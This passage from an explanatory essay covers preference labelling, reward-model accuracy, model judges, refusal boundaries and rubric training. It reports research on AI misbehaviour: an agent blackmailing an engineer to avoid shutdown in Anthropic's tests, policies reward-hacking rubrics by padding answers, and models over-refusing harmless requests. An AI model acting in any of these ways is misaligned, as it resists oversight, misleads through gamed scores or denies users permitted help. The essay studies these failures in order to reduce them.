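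To combine the votes, the researchers converted each one to a number from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), with no zero. They took the three most similar votes on each pair and rounded their average to the nearest whole number. Votes of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to zero, so they excluded the pair even though two of the three people preferred Response 1. Pairs like this made up 22% of the samples. They also excluded the 10% of pairs on which even the three most similar votes were more than two points apart.

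The cleaning raised weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, from 0.49 to 0.88. Much of that rise was inevitable because the researchers kept the votes that agreed and removed the pairs on which people disagreed. This is a reasonable way to build a general-purpose reward model, and theirs led the RewardBench rankings in October 2024. But the excluded pairs may be among the most useful in the collection for locating a preference boundary. The researchers could have kept them by using soft targets, which don't require labeling either response as the clear winner.

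Wang and colleagues did not let labellers call a tie, so that they would look closely at small differences rather than stay neutral. This partly worked. In 45.5% of the pairs whose responses had the same helpfulness rating, the combined votes still favoured one response. But labellers must also choose between near-duplicates, where the choice may mean nothing.

A single tie button would have the same flaw as a small reward gap, because it would mix near-duplicates with balanced tradeoffs. Labellers could instead have three ways to avoid naming a winner:

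- "There's no real difference" marks a near-duplicate, which developers can drop.
- "Each is better on something important" marks a tradeoff. It can enter the loss as a soft target of 0.5, or developers can ask more people.
- "I don't know enough to judge" adds nothing to the loss, and the pair goes to someone with the right knowledge.

Tired labellers may overuse all three options, so developers would need to compare how often each person chooses them. Wang and colleagues allowed one kind of abstention, "neither response is valid", for pairs whose responses were both so bad that choosing a winner was pointless, and they left those votes out of the data.

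When labellers rate each quality separately, the reward model is instead trained to predict each rating, with squared error as the loss. Somebody must still decide the tradeoff between qualities by choosing how much each counts towards an overall score. Wang and colleagues found that the extra ratings did not improve accuracy. A model trained on all five qualities scored 92.4 on RewardBench, and one trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0. The better reason to collect the extra ratings is to find out what labellers disagree about, and a sample of pairs may be enough for that.

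### What experts add

Experts should make fewer mistakes about facts, but they cost more and still disagree. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. For each of 45 prompts, a model wrote three research proposals, and four researchers scored them. Each researcher worked alone for 90 minutes on a batch of five prompts, then discussed the batch with a partner for 60 minutes and revised the scores. This took about 90 hours of expert time and produced a benchmark of 92 pairs, or roughly an hour per pair.

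A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that anyone could form a considered opinion so quickly.

To test the labels, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. They agreed 53% of the time before discussion and 49% after, so discussion alone did not increase agreement between the pairs. Agreement rose only among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, from 59% before discussion to 68% after. Researchers were that confident in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons they made after discussion.

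Discussion can be useful even when nobody changes their mind. In one case, a researcher favoured a proposal because it was a simple first step that other work could build on, while her partner disliked it because it wasn't new. They kept their rankings, but a developer reading the summary would know that they disagreed about how much novelty matters and that neither had misread the proposal. Running such discussions for thousands of training pairs would be very expensive, so they make more sense for a few dozen cases near an important boundary.

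The benchmark excludes close cases. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other experts would match the label only 77% of the time, even on these pairs.

### Model judges

Model judges cost far less but did much worse on this task. Claude Fable 5, the best of the 19 models tested, matched 60% of the labels with the most reasoning and 48% with little. The other models scored between 41% and 59%, a range that guessing could produce on 92 pairs.

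Only 18 of the 92 pairs in these results are comparison pairs in the usual sense, with two responses to one prompt. The rest compare proposals written for different prompts. On the 18 pairs, Fable 5 matched the expert's choice 31% of the time, while other researchers matched it 82% of the time. The sample is tiny, but Baig and colleagues identified a likely cause. The models favoured whichever proposal answered the prompt more directly, even though they were given the researchers' rubric, which said not to focus on that. Hiding the prompt from five leading models raised their accuracy on these pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, whereas a majority vote among judges can't correct a bias that most of them share.

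Swapping the order of the proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by 25 percentage points on average. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results reduces this problem but requires twice as many judgments.

A written specification might help by telling judges what counts as better, though judges given the same one can still disagree. Zhang and colleagues' stress test gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec and asked whether each of 5,000 responses complied with it. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of the responses, Claude and Gemini on 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8%, an average of 72%. If the judges had flagged responses at random at the same overall rate, they would have agreed about 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, the fraction of the possible agreement above chance that they reached, was 0.42. All three models date from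 2025, and they were judging single responses to deliberately difficult queries, so newer judges comparing ordinary replies might agree more.

The researchers checked examples and concluded that most disagreements came from different readings of the specification, not from carelessness. In one example, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied a detailed list of other topics. o3 accepted the response because nothing in it was false, but Claude objected that leaving out two well-established theories was itself inaccurate. On a question about how banks assess loans, Claude accepted an educational example, while o3 objected that it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice.

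Anyone who labels close cases, whether a person or a model, has some discretion where the rules don't settle the answer. How developers combine the labels can matter as much as the labels themselves. On the queries that divided OpenAI's models most, Zhang and colleagues found that all five models broke the specification 9.7% of the time if a majority of judges had to object to each response, and 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough.

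The people who wrote the specification would have to clarify which reading they intended, because more votes won't reveal it. For example, they would have to decide whether leaving out a theory counts as inaccuracy and add the answer to the text. The judges could then label the curriculum again. If they still disagreed, the developer would at least know that this ambiguity was no longer the reason.

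## Whether learning close cases changes what the model does

Even if a reward model trained on trustworthy labels ranks close cases correctly, the policy may not behave any better. In ActiveUltraFeedback, the pairs that produced the best policy also produced the worst reward model. Studies of general quality have found mixed results on how a reward model's performance relates to the policy's. Refusals offer a clearer test because developers can write requests on both sides of the line between what the model should answer and what it should refuse, then count how often it refuses each kind.

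### Strong and weak preferences

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, used labels that say which of two preferences is stronger. Given one pair in which the better reply is far ahead and another in which it barely wins, a labeller would pick the first. Their method, DPO-PoP, trains the policy to give the stronger pair a wider gap than the weaker one:

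loss = −log σ(gap of the stronger pair − gap of the weaker pair)

Both gaps are differences in the policy's scores. The weaker pair's gap serves as a margin that varies with each comparison, so nobody has to rate how strong a preference is. Training treats this margin as a constant in each update, because otherwise it could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. If both gaps are 1.5, the gradient weight on the stronger pair is 0.5, compared with 0.18 in ordinary DPO.

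Each comparison trains the model on only the stronger of its two pairs, so it matters how often each pair is the stronger one. Chittepu and colleagues tried two sampling strategies on UltraFeedback, using its ratings to decide which preferences were stronger. Iterative sampling matches every pair against two weaker ones, so the model trains on weak and strong preferences equally often. Random sampling draws two pairs at a time, which favours strong preferences. With random sampling and the same number of comparisons, a pair stronger than 90% of the others would be the stronger one about 3.6 times on average, and a pair stronger than only 10% about 0.4 times.

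The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B. A reward model judged the win rates against ordinary DPO.

| Training | Accuracy on new UltraFeedback pairs | Accuracy on RewardBench | Win rate against ordinary DPO | Length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | 75.5% | – | 11.7% |
| DPO-PoP, iterative sampling | 80.0% | 76.7% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| DPO-PoP, random sampling | 71.1% | 78.9% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

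Iterative sampling gained its nine points of accuracy on pairs with small rating gaps, and it did worse on pairs with large ones. It also produced worse replies than random sampling. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with higher accuracy under iterative sampling than under random sampling (82% vs. 71%) but a lower win rate (56% vs. 63%).

Chittepu and colleagues suspect that iterative sampling overfits to noisy labels on weak preferences. In one test that fits this explanation, they reversed up to half of the strength labels at random, and the iterative version's accuracy rose slightly while its win rate fell. Reversing half of the labels removes all information about which preference is stronger, so the high accuracy doesn't seem to depend on that information.

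Both versions still wrote better replies than ordinary DPO, although they trained on twice as many examples. The trade-off nearly disappeared in a smaller experiment with 7,500 preferences. With four comparisons per preference, both strategies reached a 77% win rate, and their accuracies were 65% and 66%. The main experiment is a reason not to treat every narrow win as equally informative, but it doesn't show that tradeoff pairs do harm, because UltraFeedback's weak preferences also include near-duplicates and rating errors.

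### Errors among the best responses

Accuracy also counts every misranked pair equally, although some mistakes affect the policy far more than others. Training multiplies each response's probability by e^(r/β), so the policy increasingly produces responses that the reward model scores highly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chasing the Tail* that errors among those responses cause most of the harm to the policy.

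Suppose the quality of a model's responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1, β is 0.1, and there are three reward models. The first scores every response correctly, the second reverses the order of the worst half of the responses, and the third reverses the order of the best half.

| Reward model | Accuracy on random pairs | Average quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 100% | 0.90 |
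| Reverses the worst half | 75% | 0.90 |
| Reverses the best half | 75% | 0.60 |

The two faulty reward models are equally accurate, but one is harmless and the other prevents most of the possible improvement over the starting average of 0.5. When the scores are correct, about 63% of the trained policy's responses come from the top tenth of the original responses and less than 1% come from the bottom half, so errors in the bottom half hardly matter.

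This argument is a good reason to label close pairs of strong responses, but it gives little reason to label equally close pairs of poor ones. That may partly explain why better accuracy on weak preferences didn't help Chittepu and colleagues more, since their weak preferences came from the whole range of quality.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with rubrics, lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria that a model uses to score a response. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then compared two responses and added criteria that distinguished them. The responses were either "good", from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, or "great", from the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. On one medical question, two great responses tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging, which only one response met.

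They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using the rubric scores as rewards. In the table, accuracy is how often the rubric scores matched GPT-4.1's judgment of which of two responses was better, with ties counted as errors. The strong responses came from Qwen3-8B and the weak ones from its base model. Win rates are against Qwen3-8B.

| Responses used to refine the rubric | Accuracy on strong responses | Accuracy on weak responses | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, health prompts |
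|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| Four great pairs from varied models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% |

As the theory predicts, refining with one great pair helped more on strong responses and produced a better policy than refining with one good pair, which helped more on weak responses. But using varied models slightly lowered accuracy on strong responses and still improved the policy, so accuracy on strong responses can't fully explain why policies improve. The great pairs may also have helped simply because a more capable model wrote them and they contained better medical advice. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, though scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, were also higher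 with great pairs than with good ones (0.316 versus 0.291).

Ranking the best responses correctly once may not be enough. *CARE* (2026) extends the theory to rewards that change during training and argues that developers have to keep checking accuracy among high-scoring responses, because the policy keeps moving towards new ones. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that even when a strong model checked the criteria, judges using the rubrics preferred the trained policy, while judges without them preferred the original model. The trained policy's responses were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics had no penalties, and the gains were mostly on criteria that reward including something. As in the heading experiment, a model trained this way can learn to add more without learning how much is too much.

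The policy also affects which errors matter. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows in a simplified model that wrong scores matter little for responses the policy almost never writes. Some errors even help. Training can get stuck on a mediocre response that is much more likely than the best one, and scoring the mediocre response too low prevents this.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design a measure of accuracy that ignores mistakes unlikely to do harm. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. The new measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. In *R-Align* (2026), two judge models had similar benchmark accuracy, but a policy trained with one kept improving while a policy trained with the other collapsed.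 Because accuracy doesn't reliably predict these outcomes, developers have to test the policy itself.

### Testing both sides of a line

To test whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, developers need both kinds, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests and one that refuses nothing gets a perfect score on harmless ones. The two kinds should also sound alike. For example, a test could pair "How do I get into my car? I've locked the keys inside" with "How do I get into a stranger's car without the keys?" XSTest, a widely used benchmark, has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. *Membrane* (2026) describes this kind of contrast as the established way to test for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests).

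A test for over-refusal needs harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. The matched prompts in *The Safety Operator* (2026) exclude requests with an openly protective purpose, such as explaining how to prevent a crime, because models almost never refuse them. Models refused the more ambiguous harmless prompts about 18–20% of the time, which a test built from openly protective requests would have missed.

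An average win rate can easily hide how a model handles close cases. Suppose 10 prompts in a general benchmark of 1,000 are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Cutting the refusal rate on those requests from 33% to 4% would change about three replies, too few to notice in the overall result. A win rate also combines errors that need opposite corrections, since a model can lose a comparison by refusing too much or too little.

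### Whether a refusal survives rewording

Two models can refuse equally often and still have very different boundaries between what they answer and what they refuse. For example, in a test of 20 harmless questions, each worded in five ways, one model might refuse all five versions of a single question, while another refuses one version of each of five questions. Both refuse 5% of the prompts, but the second model's decisions depend on wording that shouldn't matter.

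Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tried to measure this. They took 2,000 prompts from tests of over-refusal, generated five paraphrases of each, and filtered the results to about 10,000 prompts. For every prompt a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts it had accepted. They then calculated a confusion index from how much the refused prompt and each accepted one differ in the meaning of their words, the probabilities the model gives those words, and how predictable the whole prompt is to the model. The confusion rate is the share of refusals with an index of at least 0.75.

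Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts. Mistral's confusion rate was 40.9%, or about 204 refusals, and Qwen's was 0.4%, or about two.

The contrast is probably exaggerated. The average index was 0.74 for Mistral and 0.67 for Qwen, each with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the cut-off of 0.75 turns a modest difference into a very large one. The index is also indirect. The accepted prompts come from the whole collection, so they may not be paraphrases of the refused prompt. The index rises when the model processes two prompts more differently, which could happen because the prompts differ in meaning. It would be simpler to count the groups of paraphrases in which a model answers some prompts and refuses others, after people have checked that all the prompts in each group mean the same thing.

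### Training a model to draw a narrower line

The most direct test of training near a boundary used prompt pairs instead of response pairs. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political propaganda and manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. They acknowledge that where to draw this line is up to whoever deploys the model.

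To make the pairs, they started from harmful prompts in their training set. For each one, a generator wrote two new prompts on the same subject, a harmful one that the model should refuse and a harmless one that it should answer. They chose at random whether the case for refusal would be clear (40% chance), borderline (40%) or mixed (20%). They discarded malformed or off-topic pairs. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one asks for an argument that its enforcement was malicious.

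In both pairs printed in the paper, the harmless prompt is a question and the harmful one is a command. If most pairs are like this, a model could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones partly by grammar.

The researchers trained the model by self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own responses. For harmful prompts, they added an instruction to refuse and used a classifier called WildGuard to check that the model had refused. They then trained the model to give those refusals without the instruction. On harmless prompts, they penalized it for moving away from the original model's probabilities. No labeller compared two responses, so the study shows what a model can learn from close prompts but doesn't test comparison pairs directly.

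A single attempt failed to produce an acceptable refusal for 8,009 of 40,293 harmful prompts, or 19.9%. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the failures to 79. Dropping the failed prompts, as earlier methods did, might have removed the hardest cases from training.

To test the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts, López-Ávila and colleagues made 1,539 new pairs from a separate set of prompts. They compared models after four passes through the training data. Both training sets included the original harmful prompts, and one also included 4,986 harmless prompts from the training pairs.

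| Test prompts | Refused without the added prompts | Refused with them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless side of each pair | 32.9% (507) | 4.2% (64) |
| Harmful side of each pair | 91.9% (1,414) | 87.7% (1,350) |

The model refused 443 fewer harmless prompts but failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones. That is about seven fewer mistaken refusals for each additional harmful prompt it let through. Real users probably send far more harmless requests than harmful ones, which would improve this ratio, but a developer still has to decide how bad it is to let one piece of propaganda through.

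The next table compares longer training on different data mixtures. Results for the trained models are averaged over two runs after 12 passes. "Unsafe replies" is the average rate on three general tests of harmful requests, most of them unrelated to the political training.

| Training data | Harmful side refused | Harmless side refused | Unsafe replies | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
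| None | – | – | 26.3% | 2.0% |
| Refusals only | 95.6% | 63.6% | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| Refusals and general harmless prompts, answered by the model itself | 89.8% | 31.0% | 20.6% | 3.0% |
| Refusals, general harmless prompts answered by another model, and harmless prompts from the pairs | 87.4% | 1.8% | 19.0% | 9.0% |

Training on refusals alone sharply reduced unsafe replies, but it made the model cautious about almost everything, and it refused most of the safe prompts in XSTest. Adding general harmless data mostly fixed this but brought back most of the unsafe replies. The mixtures also differ in other ways, including whether the researchers retried failed refusals, so we can't isolate the effect of each ingredient from the table.

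A closer comparison suggests that training on pairs about political persuasion mainly affects how a model handles that topic. When the researchers added harmless prompts from the pairs to a mixture that already had general harmless data, Qwen's refusals on the harmless side of the test pairs fell from 53.0% to 4.6%. Its refusals on XSTest stayed at 13.2%, and its rate of unsafe replies barely changed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B showed the same pattern, with harmless-side refusals falling from 82.0% to 28.7% and little change on XSTest. In both models, refusals on the harmful side fell by 3 to 4 percentage points.

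The test may overstate how well the method works, because the same process generated the training and test pairs, and the researchers didn't finish checking for near-duplicates between them. WildGuard, which counted the refusals, had also filtered the training responses. López-Ávila and colleagues don't report separate results for clear, borderline and mixed pairs, so we can't tell whether the borderline pairs had more effect than the clear ones. A direct test would train one model on clear pairs and another on the same number of borderline pairs, then compare how often each refuses requests it should refuse and requests it should answer.

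## Whether choices alone can teach a boundary

A model can match every label near a boundary and still learn a different rule from the one the labeller used. Suppose a labeller chooses between a frank answer, which gives full details, and a cautious one, which refers the user to a doctor. The table shows the labeller's choices for three users and two rules that could explain those choices.

| User's question | Medical training? | Worst likely outcome | Labeller's choice | Rule 1: defer to expertise | Rule 2: weigh the severity of harm |
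|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist asks if a hay fever tablet will make her sleepy | Yes | Drowsiness | Frank | Frank | Frank |
| A nurse asks if he can take vitamin C before breakfast | Yes | Stomach ache | Frank | Frank | Frank |
| An office worker asks how to come off his epilepsy drug | No | Seizures | Cautious | Cautious | Cautious |
| A neurologist asks how to come off her epilepsy drug | Yes | Seizures | Not asked | Frank | Cautious |

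Both rules fit all three choices, but they disagree about the neurologist. To see why more labels of the same kind wouldn't help, write the frank answer's lead as

gap = a + b × trained + c × mild

where "trained" and "mild" are each 1 or 0. In the first three cases the two are always equal, so the labels constrain only a and the sum b + c. If a is −1, then b = 2 and c = 0 gives gaps of 1, 1 and −1, and so does b = 0 and c = 2. For the neurologist, the first version gives 1 and the second gives −1.

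Asking the labeller about the neurologist doesn't fully settle which rule they follow either. If they pick the frank answer, the rule could be to defer to expertise, or to be frank whenever the user is trained or the harm is mild. An office worker's question about hay fever tablets would distinguish these two rules. Two yes-or-no facts make only four kinds of case, but ten make 1,024. Far fewer labels are needed if labellers simply add up the facts, but developers don't know in advance whether they do.

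### What fills the gap

Robotics researchers have studied the same problem. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, describe a person teaching a robot arm to pick up a box big enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, so a reward model can fit all the labels by scoring red boxes higher. It may then score a small red box above a large blue one. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) recommends deliberately varying the combinations of such features when collecting data.

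When the labels leave a question open, a model's preference can come from the language model's earlier training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. Each model scored every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love".

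Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on the two bases, with identical comparisons and settings. The difference narrowed early in training on 77,000 comparisons, then levelled off without closing. With another dataset, the difference shrank substantially only after roughly 100,000 comparisons, and models built on Qwen still differed from the other two at that point. One-word answers are a narrow test, but the experiment shows that two developers can train on the same labels and end up with models that have different values. More labels helped, but the comparisons weren't chosen to target this difference, and fewer comparisons chosen for that purpose might have helped more.

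### What a ranking leaves out

Comparisons that covered every kind of case still wouldn't show a model how much each choice matters. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, May 2025) proves that this missing information can keep a model from getting close to the best achievable result, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons collected during training.

The proof treats a pretrained model as a fixed set of strategies for answering. Further training can change only which strategy the model uses for each prompt. There are far more possible prompts than strategies or internal categories, so the model can't give every prompt its ideal treatment. Each response has a true numerical value, but the labels show only which of two responses has the higher value.

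Under these assumptions, any pretrained model, trained by any method, falls far short of the best achievable average value for some set of values. The best achievable average is larger than the trained model's by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst case, so it doesn't predict how much an ordinary model loses.

A similar small example shows where the loss comes from. A model has three strategies for answering questions about stopping a drug, but it can't tell three prompts apart, so it must use the same strategy for all of them. The table gives the value of each strategy on the three prompts under two assumptions about the mixed reply.

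| Strategy | Values if the mixed reply is nearly ideal | Average | Values if the mixed reply is poor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain fully | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 |
| Refer to a doctor | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 |
| Do some of both | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 |

The mixed reply comes second on every prompt under both assumptions, so both produce the same labels. But it is the best strategy under one assumption and the worst under the other, and the labels alone can't determine which. If the model could recognise the third prompt, it could explain fully on the first two and refer the third user to a doctor, and the labels would be enough. So the result matters most when a model has to compromise between cases it can't distinguish.

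An obvious objection is that the noise in real labels is informative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 90–10 split implies a bigger difference in value than a 60–40 split. Zhao and colleagues reply that nobody can verify the exact relationship between disagreement and value, and that under some plausible relationships the split doesn't reveal the size of the difference. For example, people might choose in proportion to value, so that a response worth twice as much as another wins twice as often. Values of 1 and 0.5 would then produce the same split as values of 0.02 and 0.01, and nobody could tell from the labels which prompt mattered more. The earlier result by Gölz and colleagues does assume the Bradley-Terry model, but the loss in that result comes from differences between users.

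The theorem may matter less for safety training than for reasoning. Zhao and colleagues argue that comparisons mainly penalize strategies that are rarely the best on any one prompt but do well overall, such as going back to check earlier steps. When they used Gemini 2.0 Pro as a labeller to choose between two correct answers, it usually picked the one without backtracking. Comparisons could also penalize replies that both explain and urge caution, although Zhao and colleagues didn't test that.

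A few numerical scores can make up for much of what rankings omit. In the standard election version of the problem with n options, roughly (log n)² scores are enough to keep the loss within a constant factor.

### Putting a price on the difference

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives a shorter proof of a related limit. Suppose one model gives the better response to a medical prompt and another gives the better response to a spelling prompt. Two developers agree on both comparisons, but one cares more about medicine and the other about spelling. Their comparison data are identical, so any training method must give them the same model, which will be wrong for one of them.

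Their remedy is to ask labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Amounts of money can be compared across prompts, unlike ratings such as "slightly better" and "much better". They collected 25,000 of these judgements, and labellers reported that each took about 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. The amounts are hypothetical because labellers did not actually pay.

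In one test, labellers chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. A version of DPO that used the prices favoured the labeller's preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In full training on the new dataset, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). The version that used prices did better where the difference was substantive (47.2% versus 44.8%) and worse where it was stylistic (55.6% versus 66.7%).

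Choices can show which side of a preference boundary a case falls on, but not how bad it would be to put the case on the wrong side. A model that can't place every case correctly needs both kinds of information.

### Training on responses that give reasons

Anthropic has tested whether reasons help a model generalise from hard cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional tests in which a model working as an agent can reach its goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three tests.

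Researchers first generated similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 responses that a judge model had checked, all of which resisted the temptation. They then generated responses with added instructions about values such as honesty and openness, and removed those instructions before training. These responses contained more reasoning about ethics.

In a third dataset, users asked for advice about dilemmas of their own, such as whether to let automated defences on a power grid act without human approval. The assistant itself faced no temptation. Claude drafted each response, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution.

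| Training data | Rate of misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Aligned responses to scenarios like the tests (about 30M tokens) | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with responses that reason about values (about 30M tokens) | About 3% |
| A larger set of those responses (about 85M tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas (3M tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, without the final rewrite | 19% |

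Training on the advice worked as well as training on the larger set of test-like scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

Several rules can fit the same training examples. A model that learns to refuse blackmail in thousands of similar stories may have learned a broad commitment to honesty, or only a habit of behaving well in that kind of story. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone when tested. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

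The experiment used supervised training rather than comparison pairs, so it provides evidence about hard cases and reasons but doesn't test which pairs to choose. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, because the added instructions and the final rewrite could have improved the decisions or the advice as well as the explanations. The 19% result does show that difficult prompts weren't enough by themselves, since training on them without the rewrite was barely better than no extra training.

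When Kutasov and colleagues filtered the first set of responses using the preference model that Anthropic then used for RLHF, they got a worse result than with the judge. They think the preference model was poor at judging how an agent should behave in these situations. Nearly all of Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness at the time came from ordinary chats, so the comparisons used to train the model probably didn't establish this boundary.

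### Teaching the specification first

A specification can settle some of what examples leave open. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith explain most of their rules, partly because they expect unexplained rules to generalise badly. Their example is a rule to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic. A model trained to follow it even when doing so doesn't help the user might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person. A model could learn the same lesson from labels that always favour "ask your doctor", because those labels fit both a wish to protect the user and a wish to avoid blame.

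Kutasov and colleagues tested the effect of teaching a model about the constitution before training it on example conversations. They generated documents that discussed the constitution in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, along with stories about AI systems that followed it. After training on these, each model received the same general chat training. With more than 300 million tokens of documents, the blackmail rate fell from over 60% to 25%. A mixture with more emphasis on positive stories reduced it from 65% to 19%.

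The documents and stories weren't about blackmail, and the chat examples were the same for every model, so the documents must have changed how the models handled cases the examples didn't cover. The experiment can't show whether the documents affected behaviour directly or changed what the models learned from the chats. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. However, a specification can't settle a case it leaves ambiguous, and a model can know the specification's text without following it.

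### Attaching a reason to each pair

Reasons can also go into comparison data directly. In the simplest method, a labeller or a model writes a sentence explaining why one response won. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) adds a term to the DPO loss that rewards the policy for being able to produce that explanation:

loss = DPO loss − γ log π(reason | prompt, both responses, which one won)

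γ sets how much the explanation counts. The formula doesn't require the policy to use the reason when it decides how to respond, so the policy could learn to explain choices well without changing how it makes them.

Hwang and colleagues build the reason into the score. Their model represents each clip of a robot as a list of numbers and turns the written reason into a direction in the same space. It then splits the clip's numbers into a part that lies along that direction and a remainder. Suppose each list had only two numbers, size and redness, with the large red box at (3, 2) and the small blue box at (1, 0). The reason "because it's larger" would point along (1, 0), so training would tie the choice to the difference of 2 in size and not to the equal difference in redness. Real representations don't separate features this neatly, but the method was still up to 1.5 times as accurate as the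 alternatives when conditions changed, and robots trained with it did up to twice as well on new tasks.

For language models, the best evidence comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They trained judge models that list their reasons before choosing a response. Human experts had already explained their own choices, and the researchers broke those explanations into separate points. They rewarded the judge for matching the experts' points, but only if it also picked the right response:

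reward = match with the experts' reasons × correct choice (1 or 0)

One example shows why the reasons for a choice matter. A user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts preferred the response that named the product and kept to the limit. The models o3 and o3-mini both picked that response, but o3 gave three of the experts' four reasons and o3-mini gave none. Instead, o3-mini cited the emojis and, without checking the length, the response's claim to be under 100 characters.

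The table compares judges built on Qwen3 models. Accuracy is the average over two benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

| Judge | Rewarded for correct choices only | Rewarded for choices and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| 30 billion parameters | 80.3% | 84.6% |

Rewarding the judge only for its choices made its reasons worse. The share of the experts' points that it recovered fell from 25% to 21%, but rose to 37% when the judge was rewarded for both its choices and its reasons. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% under choice-only training, and almost disappeared when both were rewarded. A policy trained with the judge rewarded for both also scored higher on creative writing (69.1% versus 62.0%).

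The gains on these benchmarks show that two judges can agree on the choices and still have learned different things from them. Because the benchmarks have settled answers, though, the gains don't show that reasons help a model place a boundary between competing merits.

### Rubrics drawn from choices

Developers can also turn reasons into rubrics. For the epilepsy question, one criterion might be "gives full details if the user has medical training". Writing rubrics by hand is slow, so several recent methods extract them from existing comparisons. *OpenRubrics* (2025) prompts a language model with the responses and the preferences between them to produce criteria that explain the difference. It applies each rubric to the same responses and keeps only the rubrics that reproduce the human labels. *CDRRM* (2026) uses a similar filter. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) covers images as well as text.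 It generates five candidate rubrics per pair and revises or discards any that fail to reproduce the preference.

The filter is useful because a bad rubric can be worse than none. In *C2* (2026), a judge's accuracy fell from 55.0% to 52.8% when it used rubrics it had written itself. The paper's method trains on both helpful and misleading rubrics. With this method, an 8-billion-parameter judge did as well as one given rubrics by a model four times its size.

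But reproducing the labels isn't enough to identify the right rule. In the opening example, a rubric based on expertise and a rubric based on severity both reproduce all three choices, so both would pass the filter. The filter removes reasons that contradict the data, and developers can then use the remaining candidates to choose which case to ask about next, in this example the neurologist.

### Testing reasons on new choices

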